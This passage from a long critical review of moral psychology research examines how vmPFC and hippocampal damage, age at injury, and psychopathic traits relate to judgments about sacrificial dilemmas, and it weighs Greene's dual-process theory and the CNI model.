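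Neither 2007 study measured what the patients felt as they decided, and Koenigs and colleagues acknowledged in their reply that this evidence was missing. Moretto, Làdavas and colleagues provided some of it in *A psychophysiological investigation of moral judgment after ventromedial prefrontal damage* (2010). In healthy people, stronger skin-conductance responses before answering were associated with fewer utilitarian verdicts. *Practical Implications of Empirically Studying Moral Decision-Making* reports that the vmPFC patients showed no such responses before they endorsed harming someone. This is the most direct evidence that the missing emotion and the unusual verdicts are connected, but a correlation among healthy people doesn't prove that the bodily response changes the verdict.

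In 2011 Thomas, Croft and Tranel extended the dilemmas to harming a relative, directly or indirectly, to save strangers. The vmPFC patients again leaned towards saving the larger number. However, Tranel had also worked on the 2007 American study, and University of Iowa researchers repeatedly recruit from the university's registry, so some of the same people may well have taken part in both. Làdavas and di Pellegrino worked on both Italian studies. It is safer to treat the four studies as a finding by two research groups than as four independent confirmations.

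Patients with other conditions add some support. *Reduced empathic concern leads to utilitarian moral judgments in trait alexithymia* lists studies in which people with frontal head injuries, or with a form of dementia that damages the frontal lobes, also approved more often of sacrificing one person. These studies are weaker evidence about what the vmPFC does, because the patients' damage usually extends well beyond it.

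### Failed attempts at murder

Sacrificial dilemmas are contrived, and reasonable people disagree about them. *Damage to Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Impairs Judgment of Harmful Intent* (Young, Bechara and colleagues, 2010) used more ordinary wrongs. In one kind of story, a woman puts what she believes is poison in her friend's coffee, but it is sugar and the friend is fine. In another, she poisons her friend with what she believes is sugar. The researchers also included stories in which she meant harm and caused it, and stories in which she did neither.

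Nine patients with vmPFC damage, seven people with other brain damage and eight healthy people each read 24 such stories and rated the act in each from 1 (forbidden) to 7 (permissible). The result is new, but five of the nine patients had already taken part in the 2007 study.

The patients judged three of the four kinds of story normally, but they rated failed attempts as more permissible than either comparison group did. All nine patients rated failed attempts as more permissible than accidents. The comparison groups tended to rate accidents as more permissible, but the difference was not significant.

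The patients took some account of what the poisoner was trying to do. They rated failed attempts as worse than harmless acts, and accidents as less bad than successful attempts, and both distinctions depend on what the person believed. Young and colleagues suggest that the patients understood the intention but had too weak an emotional reaction to it, and so gave more weight to the outcome. The team didn't measure emotion during the task, but inferred this from earlier findings about such patients.

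The finding is also a problem for Koenigs and colleagues' reply to Kahane and Shackel. If learned rules are enough to condemn an obvious wrong, they should be enough to condemn attempted murder, which has nothing in its favour. Either the patients' rules are mostly about outcomes, or rules can't replace emotion as well as Koenigs and colleagues assumed. The change is hard to describe as a different but respectable moral outlook, because someone who thinks it is worse to poison a friend by accident than to try to poison her and fail seems to be judging badly.

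### When hippocampal damage has the opposite effect

Damage to the hippocampus, a structure deep in the temporal lobe that is best known for its role in memory but also helps people picture scenes, seems to push verdicts the other way. In *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making*, McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues (2016) gave the same 50 scenarios to five British men whose hippocampi had shrunk after an autoimmune illness and to eleven healthy men. The patients approved of 33.8% of the high-conflict acts, compared with 65.0% for the healthy men. The two groups did not differ significantly on the other types of scenario.

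After the task, the patients mostly said their answers to the high-conflict scenarios came from a gut feeling against harming anyone. The healthy men described a similar first reaction, but said they then thought about the lives they could save. They also reported picturing these scenes vividly, which most of the patients did not.

McCormick and colleagues contrast their patients with the six from 2007, who approved of 70.5% of the same acts. That comparison is shaky because the healthy groups in the two studies also differed. The healthy British men approved almost as often as the American vmPFC patients. The healthy Americans, judging by the 2007 odds ratio, approved only about a third of the time, roughly as often as the British patients with hippocampal damage. Each study's comparison with its own healthy group is still valid, but there is no single normal rate of approval against which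 all these patients can be measured.

The emotional evidence is also ambiguous. The patients with hippocampal damage had stronger skin-conductance responses than the healthy men to every type of scenario, including the ones about turnips, so they may have been tense throughout the session. Carl Craver and colleagues found no such shift when they gave moral dilemmas to people with damage that included the hippocampus. McCormick and colleagues point out that Craver's team asked what was morally acceptable, not "what would you do?", and that the damage in those patients was less selective. The evidence for the opposite effect is suggestive at best until somebody repeats the study with more patients.

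### What does the vmPFC contribute?

Koenigs and colleagues think the patients lack social emotions such as compassion and guilt, so the thought of harming the one person doesn't hold them back. The Ultimatum Game result is an obvious difficulty for this explanation, because rejecting an unfair offer looks like too much emotion. Scientific American's *When morality is hard to like* cites the result as evidence against general emotional blunting. *The role of social cognition in decision making* also rejects any simple explanation based on altered emotional responsiveness, and adds that players in the game stood to gain or lose real money, while nobody acts on an answer to a dilemma.

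Koenigs and colleagues reply that the injury weakens both concern for others and control over anger at personal slights. Doctors had described irritability in such patients decades earlier, so this explanation wasn't invented to rescue the theory. But a theory that allows for both too little emotion and too much can explain many results after the fact, so its proponents need to predict which one a new task will bring out.

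Amitai Shenhav and Greene proposed in 2014 that the vmPFC combines different considerations into an overall judgment. They scanned healthy people who were judging how upsetting the options in a dilemma were, which option did the most good, or which was more acceptable all things considered. The vmPFC was most active during the overall judgment. Hu and Jiang object that if the region only combined signals, damage to it would leave the aversion to sacrificing someone free to affect the verdict directly, and patients would more often refuse to sacrifice anyone. This assumes that the aversion can affect the verdict without the vmPFC. If it can't, damage would prevent it from influencing the verdict, and patients would approve of the sacrifice more often, as they do. Moretto's result is a bigger problem for the proposal, because losing the ability to combine signals doesn't explain why the bodily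 response itself is missing.

Hu and Jiang propose that the vmPFC first produces the aversion, by checking an act against a principle such as "do not kill innocent people", and then adjusts it to suit the situation. This also explains the Ultimatum Game results, since patients who can't adjust their anger at a low offer will reject it. But on this account an injury removes both the aversion to killing and the process that softens it, and these losses should have opposite effects on patients' verdicts about a dilemma. Hu and Jiang's account fits the verdicts patients actually give because they suppose that losing the aversion matters more.

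McCormick and colleagues suggest that vmPFC patients suffer a "double hit": they can't vividly imagine the scene and they don't feel the aversion, so they decide by counting survivors. Patients with hippocampal damage would have only the first problem. The evidence that vmPFC damage impairs imagination is mixed. *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Damage* (2018), a review by McCormick, Ciaramelli and colleagues, cites one study in which vmPFC patients described a single moment from their past in as much detail as anyone else, and another in which they struggled to describe how a whole event had unfolded.

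Young and colleagues think that vmPFC patients have fairly normal emotional reactions to what is in front of them, such as losing money, but weak ones to what they have to infer or imagine. That would explain how patients behave in the Ultimatum Game without a separate theory of anger, because the insulting offer is real, whereas the man on the footbridge and the poisoner's intention exist only in a story.

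Poor imagination is unlikely to be the patients' whole problem. The six patients in the 2007 study had weak skin-conductance responses even to photographs of mutilated bodies, which left little to imagine. If imagination were the main problem, the patients' verdicts would be weaker evidence for sentimentalism, because a rationalist can accept that people judge a killing differently when they can't picture it.

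## Does it matter whether the brain damage comes in childhood or in adulthood?

If people need emotion to learn morality, as the developmental claim holds, damage to the vmPFC in infancy should impair moral verdicts that the same damage at forty leaves intact. A forty-year-old learned long ago that lying and stealing are wrong. If Blair is right about how children learn this, a baby whose emotions don't work properly will learn it badly or not at all.

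Damage confined to this part of the brain is rare in young children, so researchers have tested the prediction on only a few people.

### Two people injured in infancy

Anderson, Bechara and Damasio (1999), in *Impairment of social and moral behavior related to early damage*, described two adults with prefrontal damage from infancy. One was a 20-year-old woman who had been run over by a vehicle at 15 months. The other was a 23-year-old man who had lost part of his right frontal lobe at three months, when surgeons removed a tumour. Both had seemed to recover well. They grew up in stable, middle-class families, and their siblings behaved normally.

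From the age of three, the girl hardly responded to punishment. She later stole from her family, lied constantly and abused people, and when she had a baby she was dangerously insensitive to its needs. The man ran up large debts, stole, threatened people and sometimes assaulted them. Neither expressed any guilt. Yet both had normal intelligence and could read better than most people.

The researchers gave both patients a moral interview based on Kohlberg's work. In one story, a man can save his dying wife only by stealing a drug, and the interviewer asks whether he should steal it and why. "Preconventional" answers are about punishment and personal advantage, "conventional" ones are about relationships and social order, and "postconventional" ones are about principles that could override the rules. The patients gave mostly preconventional answers, which the researchers considered typical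 of ten-year-olds. They also struggled to think of ways to settle disagreements between people.

*Preserved access and processing of social knowledge in a patient* (Saver and Damasio, 1991) had reported a very different result in a man known as EVR. He was a successful and happily married professional until he developed a tumour above his eye sockets at 35. After the surgery he divorced twice, and his business ventures bankrupted him. But when he took the moral interview at 40, his answers fell around the border between conventional and postconventional, according to *Unravelling moral cognition in acquired brain injury* (Lloyd, Montoya and colleagues, 2021), a review of 27 studies. He still knew what people ought to do, at least in a laboratory, where his answers had no consequences.

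The two kinds of patient also behave differently. Greene and Haidt (2002) note that patients like EVR are more likely to hurt themselves than to hurt others. The Iowa team behind the 1999 study had seen more than 25 people with adult-onset damage and found that they generally didn't steal or become violent.

All of this fits the developmental prediction, but the interview isn't a very good test of it, because the score depends on people's reasons and not on their verdicts. Price, Daffner and colleagues (1990), in *The Comportmental Learning Disabilities of Early Frontal Lobe Damage*, had asked two other adults with early damage about the drug story. One of them, a woman who had been hit by a car when she was four, said the husband shouldn't steal the drug because he would go to jail and then "fry in the electric chair". Her reason was childish, but many competent moral judges share her verdict.

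The other patient had suffered bleeding inside his skull in the first week of his life, and by 31 he had been in prison eight times. He said the husband should steal the drug because human life is sacred and matters more than money, which put him at the conventional level. But when he talked about having got a vulnerable woman pregnant, his main worry was that her father might kill him. His answer about the drug may have been something he had heard and was repeating. But if a good answer in the interview shows that EVR kept his moral knowledge, it seems this man's fairly good answer should count as evidence of moral knowledge too.

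### Would you lie on your résumé?

Taber-Thomas, Asp and colleagues studied moral verdicts instead of reasons in *Arrested development* (2014). They gave the 50 scenarios from Koenigs and colleagues' 2007 experiment to eight people who had suffered vmPFC damage between birth and the age of 16. They compared these patients with nine people who had suffered damage elsewhere in the brain in childhood, and reused the 2007 data from the adult-onset vmPFC patients and the healthy group (Ulu, 2014, *Egocentric, Thief and/or murderer*).

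The team divided the low-conflict moral scenarios into those where breaking a rule benefits only the person who breaks it and those where it helps others. The University of Iowa's *UI study suggests that the ventromedial prefrontal cortex is critical* (2014) summarises the results:

| Type of scenario | Example | Answers of the patients with early vmPFC damage |
|---|---|---|
| Non-moral | A choice with no moral side | Much like everyone else's |
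| Low-conflict, helping others | Lying to save people from physical harm | Much like everyone else's |
| Low-conflict, self-serving | Harming an annoying boss | More approval than in any other group |
| High-conflict | Smothering a crying baby to save a group | More approval than among people without vmPFC damage |

Patients with early and late vmPFC damage differed only on the self-serving scenarios, which included lying on a résumé, passing off personal expenses as business ones to pay less tax, and pushing the boss off a building. The early-onset patients were more likely to approve of such acts, while the adult-onset patients rejected them about as firmly as healthy people did. The early-onset patients answered the non-moral scenarios normally, so they weren't simply inclined to say yes to everything. Like other people, they also approved of the vast majority of the rule-breaking that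 would help others, so they seem to have learned that other people's welfare matters. But they gave it too little weight when it conflicted with their own interests.

Taber-Thomas himself said that the damage doesn't disrupt "moral judgment in general". If so, the study supports only the weaker developmental claim that a child with damaged emotions has trouble learning to put other people's interests ahead of his own, and not the stronger claim that such a child can't learn to make moral judgments at all.

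Age at injury seemed to matter within childhood too. Patients injured before the age of five approved of more self-serving acts than those injured between eight and seventeen, who in turn approved of more than those injured as adults. We would expect this order if children learn the basic rules early and keep them. But the two younger groups had only eight people between them, and one or two unusual patients could produce the same order. Lloyd and colleagues also conclude that earlier damage leads to greater impairment, though their review relies partly on this study and the 1999 one.

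The comparison has two other weaknesses. The early-onset patients were between 17 and 37 when they took the test, while the adult-onset patients were between 43 and 66. A 25-year-old looking for work might be more willing to pad a résumé than a 60-year-old, with or without brain damage. The nine people with childhood damage elsewhere in the brain are a useful check, since they also grew up with a brain injury but approved of fewer self-serving acts. The six adult-onset patients, however, are the same people as in the 2007 study, so their results don't independently confirm that late damage leaves these judgments intact.

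A bigger problem is that the questions asked what a person would do, not whether it would be wrong. Daniel Tranel, the senior author, described the tax scenario as asking "Is it okay to cheat on your taxes?", but someone can think tax fraud is wrong and admit that he would commit it. Many people who would pad a résumé would deny it to a researcher. The 1999 paper describes its two patients' misdeeds, and their attempts to hide them, as transparent and almost childlike. So some of the extra "yes" answers could come from weak moral motivation or unusual frankness.

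Late damage also changes some other moral judgments. Young and colleagues found that patients whose damage came in adulthood were too lenient about failed attempts at murder, and Lloyd and colleagues list a 2019 study in which ten such patients judged violent crimes more leniently than other people. Early damage seems to affect more judgments than late damage, but the difference is one of degree.

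### What else does early damage disrupt?

The vmPFC is involved in more than emotion. In 1999 the two patients also played a card game with four decks. Two decks paid $100 a card but lost money overall because of occasional large penalties. The other two paid $50 a card and made a profit. Healthy players gradually moved to the profitable decks and began to sweat slightly before they picked a risky card. The two patients kept choosing the losing decks and never developed this sweat response, although they sweated normally at a sudden loud noise.

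Anderson and colleagues suggest that the damage disrupted a system that handles reward and punishment, and so kept the patients from learning what people normally learn from them. This would explain how a girl could learn to read at school but not to stop stealing. Adults with vmPFC damage also fail the card game but keep their moral knowledge, which suggests that they needed the system to acquire that knowledge but no longer need it for recall.

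This supports the developmental claim in one sense, but it isn't clear that emotion is what's missing. A child who can't learn from losing money at cards may have a general problem with learning from consequences, which Maibom would call a failure of reason. Blair's theory specifically requires that the child isn't upset when other people are, and the card game doesn't test this because nobody else gets hurt.

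The two patients in the 1990 study also had trouble with reasoning unrelated to morality, so their childish moral reasoning may have been part of a wider immaturity. Price and colleagues showed them two healthy plants and two sickly ones, which had received different combinations of water, plant food and leaf lotion, and asked them to work out what made the difference. Neither adult could identify the plant food as the cause, although in earlier research only 15% of sixth graders had failed to show any of the reasoning the problem requires.

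Early damage also changes the life a child leads. The woman in the 1999 study had no real friends and entered the first of several treatment facilities by age 14. A child nobody wants to play with gets less practice at sharing, and a child who keeps changing schools hears less from teachers about fairness. Impulsiveness alone could start this process, and if it did, it would be misleading to say that the child failed to learn morality because she lacked the right emotions.

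These patients still have emotions. In *Consistency of neuropsychological outcome following damage to prefrontal cortex* (Anderson, Wisnowski and colleagues, 2009), all seven patients with early damage were emotionally unstable, five of them severely. They were quick to become irritable, giddy or sad, and only three clearly lacked anxiety. If emotion is what went wrong, badly regulated emotions may be as much the problem as weak ones.

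### Later and broader samples

Case reports tend to exaggerate the effects of early damage. Both of Price's patients came to the researchers' attention because of their behaviour, and someone who recovered well from a brain injury in infancy would have had no reason to see them. In the oldest case, which Spafford Ackerly and Arthur Benton described in 1948, a patient called J.P. wandered for miles as a toddler and stole cars as a young man, and surgeons found severe damage to both of his frontal lobes. But Benjamin, Schildkrout and colleagues point out that nobody explained his seizures at four or the amnesia he developed in middle age, so something else may have been wrong with his brain.

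The 2009 study partly avoided this selection problem by taking every patient in the Iowa registry who met its criteria, one of which was damage before the age of about five. Six of the seven had severe social impairments. The seventh, a nine-year-old girl with damage on the right side only, did well at school and elsewhere. None of the seven comparison patients, who had childhood damage outside the frontal lobes, was severely impaired. However, the psychologist who rated the patients knew the purpose of the study. Judging by their ages and injuries, two of the seven were probably the patients from 1999, and some may have taken part again in 2014. The ratings also covered social behaviour in general, and moral judgment is only part of that.

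Research on children outside Iowa is less clear. *Moral Reasoning in Children with Focal Brain Insults to Frontotemporal Regions* (Chiasson, Elkaim and colleagues, 2017) compared 15 patients aged 8 to 16 with 15 healthy children of the same sex and similar age. The children looked at photographs of everyday temptations, such as shoplifting or cheating at a game, and said what they would do and why. The patients made fewer morally acceptable choices, gave less mature reasons and had less empathy. Their IQs and mental flexibility were about the same as the other children's, which is evidence that poor general reasoning doesn't fully explain these differences.

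But it doesn't point to the vmPFC in particular. Going by the individual scores that Chiasson and colleagues published, the nine children with frontal damage averaged about 23 out of 50 for the maturity of their reasons, and the six with temporal damage averaged about 24. Chiasson and colleagues also cite a study of 147 children with localised brain damage, in which the location of the damage didn't predict how well the children got on socially. The effect of age at injury is also hard to isolate. According to Sullivan, Johnson and colleagues, in *Implications of age at lesion onset for neuropsychological outcomes*, the size and side of the damage, the time since it happened and a history of epilepsy all affect patients' outcomes.

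A better-controlled study would follow children from soon after their injuries, before they had lost friends and fallen behind at school. It would compare children with vmPFC damage to children who were just as impulsive and bad at planning but who reacted normally when someone else got hurt. It would ask both groups whether an act was wrong and whether they would do it, and ask the same questions of adults who had lived with their injuries for equally long.

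Children with damage higher up and further to the side, in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, would make a good comparison group because they tend to have trouble with planning and self-control. *Prefrontal damage in childhood and changes in the development of personality*, a case report, notes that such damage has usually been less disabling than damage to the vmPFC and neighbouring areas, where injury interferes with social development. If these children made normal moral judgments, poor planning would be a much less likely explanation for what went wrong in the Iowa patients.

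## What does a "utilitarian" answer to a moral dilemma measure?

Patients with vmPFC damage say yes to "utilitarian" sacrifices more often than other people do. Utilitarianism is the theory that the right act is whatever does the most good overall, counting everyone's good equally. Researchers need a theory of how people reach their answers to draw a conclusion about emotion from a "yes". The most influential one is Joshua Greene's.

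### Greene's dual-process theory

Greene proposes that two processes can compete when someone reads a sacrificial dilemma. One is a fast emotional reaction against hurting somebody, which favours "no". The other is slower, deliberate reasoning about harms and benefits, which favours "yes". Pulling a switch doesn't upset people much, so they tend to count lives and approve. Pushing a man off a footbridge upsets them much more, so they approve less often, although the same number of lives is at stake.

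If the theory is right, people who feel less horror should say yes more often because their reasoning has less to overcome, even if they reason no better than other people. Anything that hampers reasoning, such as doing a second task at the same time, should make "yes" answers slower or rarer.

In 2001, Greene and his colleagues scanned people's brains and found that dilemmas like the footbridge produced more activity in regions then associated with emotion, while dilemmas like the switch produced more in regions associated with working memory. People were also slow to approve of acts like the push, as if they had to override their first reaction. In a 2008 experiment, participants answered dilemmas while watching a stream of digits for the number 5. The extra task slowed their "yes" answers but not their "no" answers, and they said yes about as often as they did without it.

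### The case against the theory

Quinlan and Cohen (2025), in *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, argue that this evidence is much weaker than it looks. When researchers label every "yes" utilitarian and every "no" deontological, they assume that people reason in only these two ways, that each way always leads to the same answer, and that nobody makes a mistake. A study that starts by labelling answers this way can't test whether the labels are right. If half of a group says yes, for example, researchers usually conclude that half reasoned as utilitarians, but the same result could occur if everyone answered at random, or if everyone looked for the best outcome and half got it wrong.

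The brain scans have a similar problem, because the "emotional" regions are active in many other tasks. The 2001 study also compared kinds of dilemma, so it didn't show that people who said yes used different regions from people who said no.

Other studies have cast doubt on the predictions about speed. McGuire and colleagues re-analysed Greene's response times in 2009 and found that the slowness of "yes" answers depended on a few dilemmas in which hardly anybody approved of the act. Bence Bago and Wim De Neys asked people to answer immediately and then again after thinking. People said yes both times in about 74% of cases and switched from no to yes in only 11%. So most people who finally gave the supposedly slow answer had also given it straight away. Gustav Tinghög and colleagues tested more than 1,400 people and found that neither time pressure nor an extra mental task changed how often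 they said yes.

Greene had already replied to some of these objections. He largely accepted McGuire's re-analysis, but shifted his emphasis from personal versus impersonal dilemmas to utilitarian versus deontological answers. In 2007, Jorge Moll and Ricardo de Oliveira-Souza had argued that the vmPFC patients' damage extended into a region that Greene's theory linked to utilitarian reasoning, so under his theory the patients should have said yes less often. Greene answered that the damage had removed the emotional reaction, so the patients had nothing to override, and that they could still reason with a nearby undamaged region.

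Quinlan and Cohen think that such replies make Greene's theory impossible to refute. That seems too strong, since they also argue that experiments contradict some of its predictions. But they are right that the theory is too vague about how the two processes compete. The claim that people need slow reasoning to say yes also now looks doubtful.

The claim about emotion is less doubtful. Horror could put people off pushing the man even if counting the five lives takes no time. Quinlan and Cohen prefer Cohen's psychological value theory, in which people compare how much they value each option until they favour one. The theory treats reluctance to push the man as a bias towards doing nothing. They report that the theory accounts for over 90% of the variation in people's choices and response times. But something has to produce the bias, and horror is an obvious candidate.

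### Three reasons to say yes

Suppose three people approve of pushing the man off the footbridge. Ana is appalled that five people might die. Ben doesn't much care what happens to the man. Carla would rather do something than stand by. They give the same answer, but only Ana's reason resembles a utilitarian's.

Other cases could distinguish Ana, Ben and Carla. In one, the man is already slipping off the bridge, and his fall will stop the trolley unless somebody grabs his arm. Saving the five now requires doing nothing, so Ana would let him fall, while Carla would probably grab him. Ben might let him fall too, so distinguishing him from Ana requires a second case, in which the man's death achieves very little, for example only sparing the passengers a delay. Ana would object to that, and Ben might not. The standard dilemmas include neither kind of case.

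There is some evidence that people like Ben are part of the explanation. In 2011, Daniel Bartels and David Pizarro found that people who approved of sacrifices like the push scored higher on measures of antisocial personality. A later paper, *Low Levels of Empathic Concern Predict Utilitarian Moral Judgment*, found a similar link with low empathic concern, meaning little sympathy for people in trouble, but no link with the ability to take another person's perspective or with how distressed people themselves become.

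Kahane, Everett and colleagues (2015), in *‘Utilitarian’ judgments in sacrificial moral dilemmas do not reflect impartial concern*, asked whether people who give "utilitarian" answers show concern for the greater good elsewhere. In their first study, 194 Americans answered four dilemmas like the footbridge and rated how acceptable they found dishonest business practices, such as an executive padding his expense account by $3,000 a year. Those who approved of more sacrifices were more lenient about the dishonesty (r = 0.25) and scored higher on callous, manipulative traits (r = 0.29).

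A sincere utilitarian might also care less than most people about rules of property, so leniency about expenses isn't conclusive. Kahane and his colleagues therefore went on to ask, for example, how much of an unexpected bonus people would give to a charity working in poor countries. *Beyond Sacrificial Harm*, a later paper from the same group, summarises the results. People who approved of more sacrifices were no more willing to give, no less inclined to favour their compatriots, and no more likely to identify with humanity as a whole. On some measures they showed less concern for strangers than other people did. *Sidetracked by trolleys* explains that this could happen because egoists, like utilitarians, reject many conventional moral rules.

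These correlations are small. A correlation of 0.29 means that callous traits account for only about 8% of the variation in people's answers, so we can't conclude that somebody who would push the man is probably callous. Paul Conway, Greene and two colleagues argued in 2018 that such answers do reflect concern for the greater good, once researchers measure that concern separately from the reluctance to cause harm. People like Ana and people like Ben may both be common, in which case we could learn little about either group from the total number of "yes" answers.

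### Separating the reasons with the CNI model

In 2017, Bertram Gawronski and colleagues published a statistical model meant to separate the three reasons. It estimates sensitivity to consequences (C), sensitivity to moral norms (N), and a general preference for inaction (I). *Beyond Trolleyology*, by Gawronski and Nyx Ng, explains how the model works.

Participants read each story in four versions. In one story, the reader runs a hospital where a foreign student has caught a rare virus. In two versions, a drug would stop the virus from spreading, but its side effects would kill her. The virus is deadly to children and old people in one of these versions and only causes stomach cramps in the other. In the remaining two versions, the norm requires action, because the student will die unless the reader sends her home for treatment, which might spread the virus. The virus is again deadly in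 one version and causes only cramps in the other.

The model treats an answer as the outcome of up to three steps. With probability C, the person chooses whatever has the better consequences. Otherwise, with probability N, they follow the norm. If they do neither, they choose inaction with probability I and action with probability 1 − I. Someone can therefore approve of a forbidden act with net benefits, such as giving the drug when the virus is deadly, either because of the consequences or because neither consequences nor norms decided the matter and they happened to favour action:

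P(act) = C + (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I)

With made-up values of C = 0.25, N = 0.35 and I = 0.5, the probability of approval is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.5, or about 49%. The table shows what happens when one of the three numbers changes.

| Illustrative values | Forbidden act, net benefit | Forbidden act, net harm | Required act, net benefit | Required act, net harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C = 0.25, N = 0.35, I = 0.5 | 49% | 24% | 76% | 51% |
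| N falls to 0.15 | 57% | 32% | 68% | 43% |
| C rises to 0.36 | 57% | 21% | 79% | 43% |
| I falls to 0.35 | 57% | 32% | 83% | 58% |

An ordinary sacrificial dilemma gives researchers only the first column of percentages. Approval in that column rises from 49% to 57% whether people care less about the norm, care more about the consequences or become readier to act. The other three columns differ depending on which of these changes occurred, so researchers use all four to estimate C, N and I.

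Real answers seem to mix the reasons too. *Do High Psychopaths Care More about Moral Consequences than Low Psychopaths*, a study of Chinese students, used an earlier model that scores utilitarian and deontological inclinations separately. The usual "utilitarian" score correlated at 0.53 with the utilitarian inclination and −0.76 with the deontological one. Some correlation was inevitable, because the researchers calculated all three scores from overlapping answers.

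Across four CNI studies, people with more empathic concern had higher N scores, but empathic concern was not reliably linked to C or I. So when people with little sympathy approve of a sacrifice, it is probably because the norm against harm influences them less, not because they care more about the total number of lives. Psychopathic traits are also linked mainly to lower N scores. People who think more carefully have slightly higher N scores (r = 0.12) as well as slightly higher C scores (r = 0.08), which is harder for Greene's theory to explain. If following norms were just an automatic emotional reaction, careful thought shouldn't increase it.

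Among other criticisms of the model, Jonathan Baron and Geoffrey Goodwin found that participants often disagree with the researchers about which option has the better consequences or which one the norm favours. Gawronski replies that the model only describes how answers change between versions of a dilemma, whatever people are thinking. This answers the criticism but makes the model less useful for the debate about emotion. A low N score shows that the norm had little influence on someone's answers, but not whether the person lacked the relevant feeling or had it and set it aside.

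Baron and Goodwin also object that the order of the steps is arbitrary, but Gawronski's team re-analysed its original data with N before C and got the same results. Another objection, harder to dismiss, is that the I score can be estimated reliably only if some participants choose an option that both the consequences and the norm count against, such as killing the student to spare other people stomach cramps. Gawronski and Ng accept this limitation. If some of those answers come from careless reading, the I score partly measures carelessness. The I score is also the least stable of the three. When people retook the test a month later, their two I scores correlated at only 0.41, compared with more than 0.8 for C and N.

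Quinlan and Cohen add that the model still assumes people never make mistakes in applying a principle, so someone who tries to save the most lives but miscounts gets a lower C score.

### "Is it acceptable?" and "Would you do it?"

The wording of the question matters here, as it did for the scenarios about tax fraud and padded résumés. Many researchers ask participants only whether an act is acceptable or only whether they would do it, and then compare the results with those of studies that used the other question.

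Tassy, Deruelle and colleagues (2013), in *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*, asked 102 French students, 91 of them women, both whether a sacrifice was acceptable and whether they would make it. Each student answered ten sacrificial dilemmas and filled in a questionnaire about psychopathic traits. Students with more of these traits were more likely to say they would sacrifice someone, but no more likely to call the sacrifice acceptable. Only the part of the questionnaire about callousness and manipulation predicted this difference. Each extra ten points on that part went with about 50% higher odds of saying they would make the sacrifice.

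In five of the dilemmas, the victim was a member of the student's family. The students were much less willing to sacrifice a cousin than a stranger, but they judged the two sacrifices acceptable about equally often. So an ordinary reason, such as love for one's family, can make people unwilling to do something they consider acceptable.

The result for psychopathic traits is less secure. It only just reached statistical significance (P = 0.048 for the whole questionnaire), and finding a significant result for one question but not the other doesn't establish that the two differ. *Somatic Marker Production Deficits Do Not Explain the Relationship between Psychopathic Traits*, a 2020 study, also found that people with more callous traits gave more "yes" answers. It found that weak somatic markers, the bodily signals that are supposed to steer people's decisions, did not explain the link.

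Tassy and colleagues suggest that the wording of the question explains why earlier studies of psychopathy disagreed. Maaike Cima's team asked whether an act was moral and found nothing unusual, while Bartels and Pizarro asked "Would you?" and found more "yes" answers. But wording can't be the whole explanation, because Kahane and colleagues asked a larger sample what one should do "from a moral point of view", and callous traits still predicted approval.

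In the CNI studies, people were less influenced by norms when asked what they would do than when asked what was acceptable, but they also had a stronger preference for doing nothing. In an ordinary sacrificial dilemma, the first change produces more "yes" answers and the second produces fewer, so researchers who only count "yes" answers could easily miss both.

People also don't always know what they would do. Dries Bostyn and colleagues told some participants that five mice in front of them would get a painful but harmless shock in twenty seconds. Pressing a button would send the shock to a single mouse instead. Of these participants, 16% didn't press the button, while 34% of those who only read about the situation said they wouldn't. People's earlier answers to questionnaires about moral dilemmas didn't predict whether they pressed the real button.

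In 2007, Koenigs and colleagues asked patients with vmPFC damage "Would you?", so their study directly shows only that the patients were more likely to say they would sacrifice someone. The 2010 study of failed murder attempts is better evidence that the damage changes moral judgment, because its patients rated how permissible each act was.

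## Do psychopaths judge dilemmas, accidents and moral values differently from other people?

Most participants in moral dilemma studies are students or online volunteers, and few of them would reach the clinical cut-off for psychopathy. Studies of offenders are smaller, and their results conflict. Overall, the research suggests that psychopathic people's moral judgments differ only slightly from other people's, and that they differ mainly because norms against harm influence psychopathic people less.

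### Offenders and sacrificial dilemmas

In the best-known study, *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care* (2010), Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser compared 14 psychopathic offenders with 23 other offenders from the same Dutch forensic hospital and 35 healthy men. Everyone answered 21 of Greene's dilemmas, and the groups' answers did not differ significantly (P = 0.81). All three groups approved of impersonal harms, such as pulling the switch, more often than personal ones, such as the push.

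The team also gave the men a standard stress test. Levels of cortisol, a stress hormone, rose in both comparison groups but not significantly in the psychopaths. So the psychopaths seemed to react less to stress, even though they gave ordinary answers to the dilemmas. Cima and colleagues concluded that people don't need normal social emotions to judge such dilemmas, and that psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care.

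The study doesn't support either conclusion very well. On 8 of the 11 personal dilemmas in which the harm would help others, the psychopaths approved more often than the comparison groups, by 20 to 40 percentage points on four of them. Those gaps could be due to chance, but with only 14 psychopaths the study could reliably detect only very large differences, so it can't establish that psychopaths answer like everyone else. It also didn't measure whether they cared about right and wrong. They had committed serious crimes, but so had the other offenders, about a third of whom had committed murder.

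It isn't even clear how psychopathic the 14 men were. The cut-off was only 26 on the PCL-R, and the paper reports a mean score of 27.1 with a standard deviation of 8.6, which can't both be right if all of them scored at least 26.

Tassy and colleagues attribute Cima's null result to the wording of the question. But Cima's paper gives that wording as "Would you X?", and some studies that did find a difference used the same wording.

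Koenigs, Kruepke and colleagues had another explanation in *Utilitarian moral judgment in psychopathy* (2012). Some researchers think there are two kinds of psychopath. One kind has little anxiety and an inborn lack of emotion. The other is anxious and often too emotional, and becomes callous and antisocial for other reasons. If only the first kind lacks the feelings that make people reluctant to hurt someone, a study that mixes the two could miss how that lack affects their moral judgment.

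The researchers tested 24 psychopaths with PCL-R scores of at least 30 and 24 other inmates with scores of 20 or less, all from one Wisconsin prison. They divided the psychopaths into two equal groups by their scores on an anxiety questionnaire. The table shows how often each group said yes.

| Type of scenario | Low-anxious psychopaths | High-anxious psychopaths | Other inmates |
|---|---|---|---|
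| Impersonal | 73% | 79% | 59% |
| Personal | 58% | 49% | 46% |
| Personal, high-conflict | 74% | 63% | 61% |

Both groups of psychopaths approved of significantly more impersonal acts than the other inmates did, but only the low-anxious psychopaths approved of significantly more personal acts. Low anxiety alone doesn't explain the difference on personal acts, because low-anxious and high-anxious inmates who weren't psychopaths approved of them equally often.

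However, the two groups of psychopaths didn't differ significantly from each other. The researchers then compared the least anxious third of the psychopaths with the most anxious third, eight men in each, and found a significant difference (79% against 60%, P = 0.01). They hadn't planned this comparison in advance, and their calculation seems to treat each man's ten answers as if they came from ten different people. A man who approves of one sacrifice will probably approve of others, so the result is less certain than it looks.

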